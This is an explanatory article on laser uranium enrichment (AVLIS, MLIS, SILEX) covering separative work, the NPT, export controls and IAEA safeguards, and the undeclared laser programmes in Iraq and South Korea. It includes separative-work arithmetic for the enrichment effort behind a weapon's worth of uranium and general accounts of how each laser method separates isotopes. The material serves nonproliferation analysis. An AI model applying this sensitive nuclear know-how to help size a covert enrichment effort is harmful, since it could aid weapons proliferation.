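# Laser uranium enrichment and the export control of new enrichment methods

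## What enrichment is, how it is measured and why it is controlled

Laser uranium enrichment is a group of methods that use finely tuned light to separate uranium-235 from the rest of natural uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope (form of the element) that sustains the chain reaction in a power reactor or a bomb. Laboratories have pursued laser enrichment since the 1970s, but all the plants that sell enriched uranium today still use gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. The leading laser method is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), an Australian process that the company Global Laser Enrichment wants to use at a plant in Kentucky.

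American power plants use about 13 million units of enrichment work a year, and American enrichment plants supply about 4.8 million, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. Russia provides roughly 44% of the world's enrichment services, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). A cheaper and more compact method would help fill the gap between American demand and supply. It might also help a government develop nuclear weapons in secret, which has been a worry about laser enrichment from the start. Governments have responded with classification, export rules and inspection. Whether those controls can keep pace with better methods depends partly on the physics and arithmetic of enrichment.

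### Isotopes, fuel and weapons

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but uranium-238 has 146 neutrons and uranium-235 has 143. Mined uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of a lighter isotope. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235, whereas splitting uranium-238 takes fast ones. Most power reactors rely on slow neutrons, and few of them can run on uranium with so little uranium-235.

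Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium above its natural 0.7%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) as uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium with 20% or more (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Nearly all commercial reactor fuel is enriched to between 3% and 5%. Many of the advanced reactors now in development would use fuel enriched to between 5% and just under 20%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, though HEU also fuels naval reactors and some research reactors. HEU and plutonium are the most common materials for nuclear explosives, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, so enrichment is one of the two main ways to produce material for a bomb.

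The 20% line between LEU and HEU does not correspond to a physical change in the uranium. A machine that can enrich uranium from 0.7% to 5% uses a difference between isotopes that is still present at higher enrichments, so an operator can reach weapons grade by feeding the enriched product back in or connecting the machines in a longer chain. The line still matters in practice because it affects how long a state would need to make finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days starting from HEU metal and 3 to 12 months starting from LEU, which must first be enriched further. Both estimates assume that every necessary facility already exists.

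### Diffusion, centrifuges and cascades

Two isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the established enrichment methods separate them by mass. These methods use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine. *Uranium Enrichment*, a public guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives two reasons for using UF6: it is a gas at a workable temperature, and fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two molecules comes from the uranium. A molecule with uranium-238 has a mass of about 352 atomic mass units and one with uranium-235 about 349, a difference of less than 1%.

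Gaseous diffusion, the first large-scale method in the United States, pumped the gas against a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move slightly faster at a given temperature, so they strike the barrier more often and pass through it slightly more readily. This leaves the gas on the far side slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas left behind. Each such step is called a stage, and its strength is measured by the separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. A factor of 1 means no separation. For diffusion the theoretical maximum is the square root of 352/349, or about 1.004. Because each stage achieved so little, a plant needed many hundreds of them in a row, and pumping gas through them all took enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges have now replaced diffusion everywhere.

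A gas centrifuge spins UF6 inside a cylinder. The rotation drives heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, and scoops draw off the two streams separately. The separation factor is well above that of diffusion, so a centrifuge plant needs far fewer stages. But each machine handles little gas, so each stage consists of many machines working in parallel. The stages are linked in a cascade, in which the enriched stream moves up to the next stage and the depleted stream returns to the one below to recover the uranium-235 still in it. Enriched product leaves at the top, and depleted uranium, called tails, leaves at the bottom.

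Laser methods instead use the fact that atoms or molecules containing uranium-235 absorb slightly different colours of light from those containing uranium-238. A laser of exactly the right colour can therefore act on one and have little effect on the other. In principle this allows a much larger gain per stage, which is why the technology raises both commercial hopes and security worries.

### The separative work unit

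A plant's output in kilograms is a poor measure of its capability, because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes far more effort to produce than a kilogram enriched to 3%. The enrichment a machine achieves is also a poor measure, because a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope would spin just as before but enrich nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts that the physicist Paul Dirac addressed this in 1941 by assigning a "value" to any mixture of isotopes and rating a machine by the value it adds.

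To find the right function, suppose that a stage splits a stream into two halves, one slightly richer and one slightly poorer than the original. If $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235, the shift in either direction is proportional to $x(1-x)$, which vanishes for a pure isotope. The value added is proportional to the square of that shift times the curvature of the value function. For the same machine to earn the same credit whatever the mixture, the curvature has to be $1/[x^2(1-x)^2]$. The standard solution is

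$$V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. Tails with little uranium-235 left therefore have value too, because stripping them took work.

Separative work is the value of what comes out of a plant minus the value of what went in. With $P$, $W$ and $F$ for the masses of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and $x_P$, $x_W$ and $x_F$ for their uranium-235 fractions,

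$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

Since $V$ is a pure number, $S$ is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one separative work unit (SWU). Conservation of total uranium ($F = P + W$) and of uranium-235 ($F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$) determines the masses. *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), an MIT course handout, explains why the industry buys and sells in this unit. In an ideal cascade, separative work is proportional to the total flow of material through the stages. Energy and capital costs are also proportional to that flow, so the cost of an enrichment job is proportional to its SWU.

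Take one kilogram of uranium at 5%, made from natural feed (0.711%), with tails at 0.25%. The balances give

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{0.05 - 0.0025}{0.00711 - 0.0025} \approx 10.3$$

so the plant takes in 10.3 kg of natural uranium and leaves 9.3 kg of tails. The values are 2.65 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, before rounding, gives

$$S \approx 2.65 + 55.44 - 50.17 \approx 7.9 \text{ SWU}$$

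The operator can use less uranium by doing more separative work, or the reverse. With tails at 0.2%, the same kilogram needs only 9.4 kg of feed but about 8.9 SWU. When natural uranium is expensive and enrichment is cheap, it pays to extract more uranium-235 from the tails, and old tails can become worth enriching.

### How little a weapon needs

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For HEU, a significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235. This amount allows for unavoidable processing losses and is not the same as a critical mass, which is the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

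About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The formula gives 208 SWU per kilogram of this enriched uranium, again with natural feed and 0.25% tails, or about 5,800 SWU in total. Tails of 0.3% would lower the total to about 5,400 SWU. A reasonable working range is 5,000 to 6,000 SWU.

Commercial plants are much larger. The Georges Besse II centrifuge plant in southern France has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year, which its owner Orano is raising to 10 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). *Uranium Enrichment*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, records that the plant replaced a diffusion plant dating from 1978. Urenco, a European enrichment company, has 5.1 million SWU a year at Almelo in the Netherlands and had 4.9 million at Eunice in New Mexico in 2023,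 according to the Panel's *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). The laser plant planned for Kentucky could reach 6 million, NTI reports. One significant quantity would take about a thousandth of that annual capacity, or some eight and a half hours of the plant's separative work. This compares only effort, because operators arrange commercial cascades to make LEU and could not switch them to weapons uranium for a few hours.

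Plants that make the feed for enrichment can also process many times the amount that matters for safeguards. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of natural uranium as 10 tonnes. The WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, an independent directory, lists UF6 conversion plants with nominal capacities from 64 tonnes a year at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina to 15,000 tonnes a year at Pierrelatte in France. Even the Argentine plant's capacity is about six significant quantities a year.

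Producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 208 SWU, of which about 165 go into enriching from 0.7% to 5% and only about 43 into enriching from 5% to 90%. The early steps take more work because they must remove a large mass of uranium-238, which leaves much less material for the later steps to process. Ordinary reactor fuel therefore embodies about four-fifths of the work needed for weapons uranium, and fuel enriched to just under 20% embodies more than nine-tenths, so a stock of LEU matters to inspectors almost as much as the enrichment machines do.

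A process can therefore fail commercially and still matter militarily. A fuel supplier has to deliver millions of SWU a year, reliably and at a lower price than centrifuge plants. At the illustrative price of 100 dollars per SWU in MIT's handout, the separative work in one significant quantity costs about 580,000 dollars. A process ten times as expensive could not compete in the fuel market, but the same work would cost about 5.8 million dollars, which is a small sum for a weapons programme.

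This arithmetic shows that commercial failure, on its own, is weak evidence that a process is safe, but the argument has limits. The prices are for large, mature plants, and a small secret plant would also have to pay for its own research, failures and idle time. Some of the faults that make a process fail commercially, such as lasers that break down or material that remixes after separation, would also hinder a weapons team. And the SWU measures the quantity of separation work, not whether a given process can reach 90% enrichment.

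### The treaty and the controls

The legal background is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others to make them. All other members undertake not to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not ban enrichment. A member without nuclear weapons may build an enrichment plant for reactor fuel if it declares the plant and admits inspectors, so the controls have to deal with a lawful technology.

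The oldest control is secrecy. Governments classify the designs of enrichment equipment and the details that make a process work. American law has a special category for this information, Restricted Data, which can cover even work that a private company funded itself. Secrecy slows copying, but it cannot stop scientists elsewhere from discovering the same physics.

Article III of the NPT forbids members to export specially designed nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the material it handles will be under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, keeps agreed lists of such equipment and of ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses. Lasers are hard to control through these lists because hospitals, factories and universities also buy them.

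The third control is safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts them on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. For years inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, but in the early 1990s the agency had to confront undeclared material and activities in some states with such agreements. It responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. States that voluntarily adopt the protocol give the IAEA wider information, for instance on their uranium mines, and wider access, so that inspectors can look for undeclared material and activities as well as check what the state reported. Even with the protocol in force, the IAEA promises credible assurance rather than certainty, and it relies on the risk of early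 detection to deter violations.

Safeguards obligations also differ by country. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each lists civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The laser plant planned for Kentucky would come under the American agreement, whereas safeguards on the same plant in Australia or Japan would be a treaty obligation.

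## 1970s to 1999: the first laser methods and the first warnings

In 1961, a year after the first laser worked, the US Atomic Energy Commission's Mound Laboratories in Ohio began a secret study of using lasers to enrich uranium. The company Radioptics proposed the same idea to the Commission in 1963 and later sued it, unsuccessfully, over trade secrets, and a French group obtained a patent in 1965, as Hecht recounts in *Laser Isotope Enrichment*, a history of the field. None of them had a laser of the right colour. The dye laser, which can be tuned from one colour to another, solved that problem, and the growth of nuclear power gave a reason to fund the work. In 1972 the Commission started rival projects at two of its weapons laboratories. Livermore, in California, chose to work on uranium atoms, and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, on molecules of uranium hexafluoride.

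### How a laser tells isotopes apart

An atom or molecule can hold only certain amounts of energy. It absorbs light that carries exactly the energy needed to lift it from one permitted level to another, so each substance absorbs its own set of colours. The three extra neutrons in uranium-238 make its nucleus slightly heavier and larger than that of uranium-235. This shifts the electrons' energy levels, and therefore the colours the atom absorbs, by a tiny amount.

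In a molecule the isotopes also differ in how fast the atoms vibrate. A simple model treats two atoms as masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ joined by a spring of stiffness $k$. They vibrate at the frequency

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

A heavier uranium atom makes $\mu$ larger and the vibration slower. The difference between isotopes is very small, because fluorine is so much lighter than uranium that it does most of the moving, and $\mu$ stays close to the fluorine mass for either isotope. An ordinary lamp emits a broad band of colours and would excite both isotopes, whereas a good laser puts nearly all its power into a band narrow enough to excite only one.

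Scientific American (1977) printed photographs of a demonstration with iodine. Laser light passed through two cells, one holding iodine-127 and the other iodine-129, and both gases glowed orange. The experimenters then placed some iodine-127 inside the laser, where it suppressed the colours it absorbs. Without those colours in the beam, the iodine-127 cell went dark while the iodine-129 kept glowing.

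Making one isotope glow changes its atoms only briefly, because they soon lose the added energy. To separate that isotope from the other, an enrichment process has to change the atoms in some lasting way while they are excited, and then collect them.

AVLIS (atomic vapour laser isotope separation), the Livermore method, separates isotopes by electric charge. The operator turns uranium metal into vapour and shines tuned light through it. Uranium-235 atoms absorb enough light to lose an electron and become positively charged, while uranium-238 atoms stay neutral. An electric field then draws the charged atoms to one collector, and the neutral atoms carry on to another.

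MLIS (molecular laser isotope separation), the Los Alamos method, separates uranium-235 chemically. One laser makes the molecules containing uranium-235 vibrate, and a second breaks a fluorine atom off the vibrating molecules. The resulting compound is a solid that can be filtered out of the gas.

Hecht argues that the isotopes mixing again before anyone could collect them was a more basic problem than picking out the right isotope, which laser specialists tended to regard as the hard part. In MLIS, a molecule that had lost a fluorine atom could take another from its neighbour. If the neighbour contained uranium-238, the wrong isotope then fell out of the gas. In AVLIS, a charged atom could pick up an electron on the way to the collector and drop out of the enriched stream.

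Livermore announced the first results in June 1974. A 1975 photograph shows four milligrams of uranium, enriched to 3%, at the bottom of a test tube. Los Alamos succeeded in 1976 but kept the details secret until 1978. Hecht, a reporter for the trade magazine *Laser Focus*, toured the laboratory and heard nothing about uranium results. A few days later, a university researcher telephoned him and suggested that he ask Los Alamos, "Have you enriched macroscopic quantities of uranium?" He did, and delighted officials said yes and explained the process. Hecht concludes that the security office had allowed them to disclose it only if someone asked that exact question.

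### What the laboratories hoped for

Four milligrams is very little, but enriching natural uranium to 3% multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by more than four. A diffusion stage could raise that ratio by less than half a per cent. If one laser step could replace hundreds of diffusion stages, a plant might be small and use little electricity.

Energy made up about 80% of the operating costs of diffusion, according to the National Research Council's *Alternative Applications of Atomic Vapor Laser Isotope Separation Technology* (1991). AVLIS was meant to enrich uranium for less than half the cost of any competing method, and government reviewers thought it might cost 25 to 50 dollars per SWU. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the programme, used the lower figure in 1985 and compared it with 70 to 80 dollars for diffusion. The department also hoped to use tails as feed.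 The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had earlier reported that the department believed an advanced method could cost substantially less than either diffusion or centrifuges (GAO, 1982).

A weapons programme needs so few SWUs that a lower price for each would make little difference. Small buildings and low power use would matter more, because they would make a secret plant easier to hide.

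### The warnings of 1977

Some scientists doing the work were worried too. C. Paul Robinson, who directed the Los Alamos programme, told Science News that the uranium method "could cause a worsening of the nuclear weapons proliferation problem".

Two articles in 1977 brought the worry about proliferation to a wider public. Barry Casper asked in the title of his *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article whether laser enrichment was "a new path to proliferation", and Allan Krass subtitled his *Science* article "The Proliferation Connection". Both appeared while laser enrichment was still a laboratory experiment, years before any government had to decide whether to build a plant.

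The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published a study of proliferation in the same year. A government paper on lasers in its appendices argued that a state that wanted a bomb and had no enrichment plant would normally think first of plutonium. It would need a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel, which might take an advanced country four to six years or more and a less developed one ten or more. Plutonium is also dangerous to handle. Uranium is easier to work with and many countries have ore, so more governments might prefer it if laser technology became generally available. The paper judged that the detection systems of the day would be of limited use against a plant that needed so little space and power, so these governments might also expect to avoid detection.

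The paper considered terrorists a much smaller threat, rating their near-term capabilities as extremely low. It also acknowledged the limits of control. More than thirty years of American secrecy about diffusion had helped keep the process from spreading widely, but had not stopped other industrial countries from developing it themselves. Secrecy about laser methods could also delay their spread, if the other countries working on them kept their results secret too. Export controls could slow a foreign programme and raise its costs, but officials could not yet list the most important parts because nobody knew what a working plant would contain.

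The paper's argument depended on the assumptions that laser enrichment would work outside the laboratory and that many countries would be able to obtain it. In 1977 there was little evidence for either.

### The reply that the engineering was too hard

Arthur Kantrowitz, the founder of Avco-Everett, had the same worry some years earlier. His research company had developed its own version of the atomic method and joined with Exxon to commercialise it. In a 1985 interview quoted by Hecht, he recalled his first reaction: "A garage operation for separating uranium isotopes is a frightening thing." He imposed extra security on the work. As he learned how complicated the process was, he came to think that it was "not an easy way to make a bomb", though it might be an easy way to make a thousand bombs.

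His firm had a commercial interest in the technology, so it is reasonable to discount his reassurance a little. It also applied only to terrorists. A method suited to making a thousand bombs might appeal to a government with a strong industrial base.

By 1979 the claim of safety had made the news, in Physics Today's *Laser enrichment process called proliferation resistant* (1979). The magazine noted that details about any of the programmes were hard to get, because governments classified much of the work and companies kept the rest confidential. Outsiders therefore could not easily check such a claim.

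A panel of the Energy Research Advisory Board, which advised the Department of Energy and had reviewed its laser programmes, gave a better-informed judgement in November 1980. One member was Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. According to Cochran and Sands (1983), in testimony to Congress, the panel found that the advanced methods did not pose a greater risk than diffusion or centrifuges and would not be the best choice for a country seeking a bomb, though this might change. Cochran was a critic of the department, so his agreement with this finding is more persuasive than Kantrowitz's word.

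The panel still did not think the department could ignore the problem. It had seen no evidence that the programme was seriously considering designs that would make diversion harder, and it wanted proliferation treated as a central design problem. It was also more uneasy about a third method, plasma separation, which uses electromagnetic fields instead of lasers. Plasma separation relied on more established hardware and could be economical in smaller units.

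### How the United States chose AVLIS

By the late 1970s the Livermore and Los Alamos programmes together cost about 100 million dollars a year. Exxon and Avco's private venture spent more than 70 million dollars in total before it closed in 1981, when the government refused to pay for a demonstration plant. In 1980 the Department of Energy had judged that Livermore's design would be cheaper in the long run.

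In 1982 the department chose AVLIS for large-scale development and dropped MLIS and plasma separation as ways to enrich uranium. Hecht says that scientific and political considerations both played a part. AVLIS would still have to compete with an improved centrifuge. *Laser separation of uranium chosen for scaleup*, a report in the journal *Chemical & Engineering News*, gave about 1990 as the expected date for choosing between the two, but the department chose AVLIS in 1985.

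The United States was choosing a new enrichment technology when it did not need more capacity, so AVLIS could be justified only if it was cheaper. Growth in nuclear power had slowed after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, and European and Soviet suppliers were taking American customers. Cochran and Sands counted 27.3 million SWU of annual capacity at the three American diffusion plants, about twice what American reactors use today. They thought this would meet even optimistic forecasts of demand until at least the late 1990s.

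The department planned to phase out diffusion except for making HEU, because it had not configured the Livermore process for that. The limitation came from the plant's design, so it does not show that AVLIS is physically limited to enriching uranium for reactor fuel. But it means we can learn little from the American programme's later uranium tests about how hard the step to weapons uranium would have been.

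### The plan to use AVLIS on plutonium

The American government was meanwhile preparing to use laser separation for its own weapons. Reactors that make plutonium-239 for bombs also make some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and is undesirable in a weapon. A laser tuned to one of these isotopes could separate it from the other. Livermore and Los Alamos had both worked on this since 1975, but the effort stayed small for some years, costing about 5 million dollars in 1980. The Reagan administration, which planned more than 14,000 additional warheads over a decade, raised the budget to 76 million dollars in 1983. That year AVLIS beat MLIS in a second competition, this time for plutonium.

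In 1980, according to Cochran and Sands, the plutonium research depended on a mainly civilian programme. The change made the civilian uranium project depend on weapons budgets, which by 1983 paid for most of the laser work.

Cochran and Sands considered the plutonium plan the greatest proliferation risk in the whole programme. The department wanted to purify 10 to 15 tonnes of plutonium, about half of which came from civilian research reactors or was still in use there. American law forbade using plutonium from licensed power reactors in weapons but did not mention research reactors. The United States had spent three decades asking other countries to keep peaceful and military nuclear work apart, and it was now proposing to use civilian plutonium in bombs. Bolef and Palmer (1984) made a similar argument in *Laser isotope separation* about the danger of reconnecting civilian nuclear power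 to the military.

They also doubted that the plan was necessary, because the department could bring its non-civilian plutonium up to weapons grade by blending it with purer material, without an expensive new technology. That left access to the civilian stock as the main argument for the laser plant, and Congress could remove that argument by closing the gap in the law.

In early 1990 the Secretary of Energy indefinitely postponed the plutonium plant in Idaho. The National Research Council attributes the decision entirely to the country's changed need for plutonium, not to any fault in the technology. Livermore had already run plutonium through plant-scale equipment in 1984.

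### France, Japan and South Africa

Other governments also ran programmes. France developed an atomic process called SILVA and continued with it until 2003. South Africa worked on a molecular process from the 1980s until the late 1990s. Japan supported research on both.

None of the three built a commercial laser plant, and they had other options. By 1991 Japan was installing centrifuges, and the National Research Council records that Japanese and French developers were also promoting chemical enrichment methods. France eventually replaced its diffusion plant with centrifuges. The three laser programmes matter to the American story mainly because they limited what American secrecy could achieve, since several other teams would have been working on laser enrichment even if Livermore had disclosed nothing.

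### The end of American AVLIS in 1999

The uranium programme continued for nearly a decade after the plutonium plan ended. GAO found in August 1991 that independent experts expected the AVLIS demonstration to succeed. But it also found that by the end of 1992 the demonstration would not produce enough cost information for a full decision about a plant, and the department would not have shown how to fit AVLIS into the existing fuel industry. Fitting it in was difficult because the industry handles uranium as UF6, while AVLIS needs it as metal, which is harder and more expensive to work with. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the project to a new government corporation, which would have to persuade private investors to pay for it.

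Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) to take over the government's enrichment business. The transfer left AVLIS on standby until July 1994. Livermore completed its pilot plant in the autumn of 1997 and processed several thousand kilograms of uranium there over the next year and a half.

By then enriched uranium was cheap. The end of the Cold War had left Russia with a large surplus of HEU, which it diluted into reactor fuel and sold to USEC under an agreement. GAO reported that USEC paid about 1.6 billion dollars from June 1995 to October 2000 for more than 3,000 tonnes of LEU made from about 103 tonnes of HEU. If the HEU was about 90% enriched, producing it had taken about 21 million SWU, or about 4 million for each year of deliveries. A large enrichment plant produces about that much in a year, but this supply did not require building one.

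The government sold USEC to private shareholders in 1998. On 9 June 1999 the company suspended AVLIS. USEC (1999) said that recent tests had revealed problems that would take at least another year to solve and would push the cost of a commercial plant above the earlier estimate of 2.5 billion dollars. Even if the problems were solved, it expected the return to be too low for the risk, given the trend in enrichment prices. It had spent about 100 million dollars on AVLIS since privatisation and would now look at centrifuges and at SILEX, the newer Australian laser process.

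Bruce Warner, who led the AVLIS programme at Livermore, told Laser Focus World (*US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS*, 1999) that he was "stunned and dismayed". He admitted to difficulties with the separator, the part that collects the charged atoms, and to a disappointing year, but insisted that there were "no show stoppers" and that AVLIS worked. USEC's spokeswoman said the company was not claiming that the technology could not work, only that fixing it would take a significant investment of time and money.

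Both sides had interests to defend, but their accounts are fairly consistent. The plant had reached 80% of its target enrichment efficiency in several tests, including a 290-hour run in March 1999. Engineers had upgrades ready to close about half of the remaining gap and planned to close the rest while designing the commercial plant. A government laboratory could see that as steady progress, but a newly private company with dividends to pay and rising costs at its old plants had good reason to stop.

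The magazine put federal spending at 1.8 billion dollars over 26 years, excluding USEC's 100 million. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives a total of about 2 billion.

### How the warnings fared

The warnings were based on sound physics, since lasers did pick out uranium-235 and could produce far more enrichment in one step than diffusion or a centrifuge. But the methods of the time did not lead to the small, cheap and simple plants that people had expected. There is no public evidence that any state has made a weapon with laser-enriched uranium, although inspectors later uncovered secret laser work in Iraq, South Korea and Iran.

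Engineering difficulties explain much of this. Two of the world's best-equipped weapons laboratories worked on the problem, and after 25 years the surviving project was still short of its target. Kantrowitz was right that nobody would do it in a garage. But the American experience probably makes the process look harder than it would be for a determined government, because Livermore wanted a plant that could run continuously and undercut every other supplier. A weapons programme would not need that, but it would have had to develop the process with far less money and expertise than Livermore had.

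The American uranium programme ended for economic reasons. If enrichment prices had been rising in 1999, USEC might well have paid for another year of work, and AVLIS might have become an industry with suppliers and trained staff in several countries. Laser technology never became generally available, so the 1977 paper's warning about what would happen if it did remains untested.

There is little evidence that controls were decisive. Secrecy may have slowed some foreign programmes, but it did not prevent them. The two clearest decisions to stop came in 1990, because less plutonium was needed, and in 1999, because the commercial outlook was poor, and neither was meant to prevent proliferation.

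Centrifuges, the older technology, were the more immediate danger. At the end of 1975 A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, went home to Pakistan with the knowledge to start an enrichment programme there. The government paper of 1977 still offered centrifuges as an encouraging precedent for lasers. According to the paper, secrecy had protected American centrifuge designs very effectively, and since 1960 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to classify their own work as well.

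## Secret laser enrichment found in Iraq, South Korea and Iran

The warnings of 1977 were about governments that might enrich uranium with lasers and expect nobody to notice. The IAEA later found that Iraq, South Korea and Iran had at least tried. All three had joined the NPT and signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, but none told the agency about its laser enrichment work.

### Iraq: thirteen years hidden and no proven result

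In 1981 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission told the Laser Section at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research site, to work on laser enrichment. Some staff took up the molecular method and others the atomic one. The IAEA knew nothing about this work for the rest of the decade.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) far wider powers in Iraq than ordinary safeguards allow, and inspectors soon uncovered a large secret weapons programme. When they asked about lasers that October, a senior official stated twice in writing that Iraq had never done any laser enrichment and so had no staff who had worked on it. The inspectors found it hard to believe that Iraq had explored so many enrichment methods and ignored this one, but they had no evidence to pursue, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions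 687, 707 and 715* (1995).

In May 1994 other governments told the agency that Iraq had invested significant resources in both laser methods. The agency searched its existing information on Iraq and found several laser activities that now looked relevant. That summer it sent a team that included five experts in laser enrichment, who spent five days on the question. On the fifth day, a speaker at a seminar the Iraqis gave for the inspectors acknowledged the programme. It had been secret for about thirteen years, and inspectors with exceptional powers had been working in the country for the last three.

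The IAEA found no sign that Iraq's Laser Section had ever run an experiment that separated uranium isotopes, and learned that Iraq had downgraded the project in 1987 and moved key people elsewhere. But Iraq had not yet disclosed everything. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, a history based mainly on inspectors' findings, adds that the agency learned more after August 1995, including that Iraq had tried the atomic method in 1986 and 1989, with inconclusive results both times.

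The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reached much the same conclusion from a report by Faleh Hassan Hamza, who had led the laser research. Hamza's team could not confirm that it had separated any uranium with the atomic method. With the molecular method it enriched sulphur, but it could not get repeatable results with uranium. The Survey Group says the work ended in 1988, which conflicts with an experiment in 1989, but none of the accounts describes Iraq as having succeeded in enriching uranium with lasers.

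Iraq made some laser components itself and tried to buy the rest abroad. Iraqi scientists and officials told inspectors that export controls, and several companies' refusal to sell, had severely hampered them by denying them critical equipment. They had reason to blame suppliers for their failure, but Hamza's own review also concluded that Iraq had neither the industrial base for laser enrichment nor the ability to buy what it needed. This is better evidence that supply controls had an effect than anything in the history of the American programme.

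By 2002, some scientists from Iraq's former laser enrichment programme, working at a state company, had developed a type of laser that can be used in enrichment. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had resumed laser enrichment. Looters apparently took the laser in 2003, and the group could not trace it.

Iraq got further with other methods. Its main effort was electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Iraq experimented with the process at Tuwaitha and intended a complex at Tarmiya to support it on an industrial scale, according to Physics Today (1992). The Wisconsin Project records that Iraq declared it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% and another 685 grams at 3%. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3% of a significant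 quantity. Even a small diffusion project measurably separated uranium isotopes before Iraq dropped it in 1989, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996).

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq wanted a bomb quickly. It planned to seize the HEU in its research reactor fuel rather than rely on any of these methods, but the war stopped the plan. The fuel was under IAEA inspection and contained about 41 kg of uranium-235.

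### South Korea: 200 milligrams, some of it highly enriched

South Korea's experiments were smaller than Iraq's programme and far more successful. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon began elementary laser research in the 1960s, then worked on the molecular method in the 1970s and 1980s and on the atomic method in the 1990s. In early 2000 its scientists used the atomic method on natural uranium and made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). South Korea reported an average enrichment of 10.2% and a maximum of 77%. The IAEA's preliminary analysis of the product also gave an average of about 10%.

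At the 10.2% average, the scientists had multiplied the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 16, and at the 77% peak by more than 460. The American uranium tests had not established whether the atomic method could reach such levels. The Korean experiments showed that it could, in a laboratory and in minute amounts.

The 200 milligrams contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, and a significant quantity is more than a million times as much. The scientists had started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium, so less than a tenth of one per cent of its uranium-235 ended up in the product. Enriching a tiny amount of uranium to 77% does not show that the method can do so at a useful rate.

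About 14 scientists took part. South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised the experiments and that the government did not know about them until June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* traces the experiments to a project on gadolinium, a metal with an isotope that absorbs neutrons, and suggests that KAERI thought it could keep the uranium work secret because the quantity was small. The equipment came from KAERI's laser programme, which had received foreign help that the agency said it would look into. The uranium came from a stock of about 154 kg of metal that South Korean laboratories had produced in the 1980s without declaring it.

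The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The country's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre the next month, but South Korea would not let them take environmental samples (swabs of dust that can contain traces of nuclear material) and still maintained that its laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material. On 23 August it admitted the experiments in the initial declaration that the protocol required. The enrichment had been secret for four and a half years, and KAERI had been using uranium in related tests since 1993.

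So the government disclosed the experiments itself. The protocol required it to make a formal statement that the agency could check, with samples if necessary, and officials may well have decided that it was safer to confess than to be found out.

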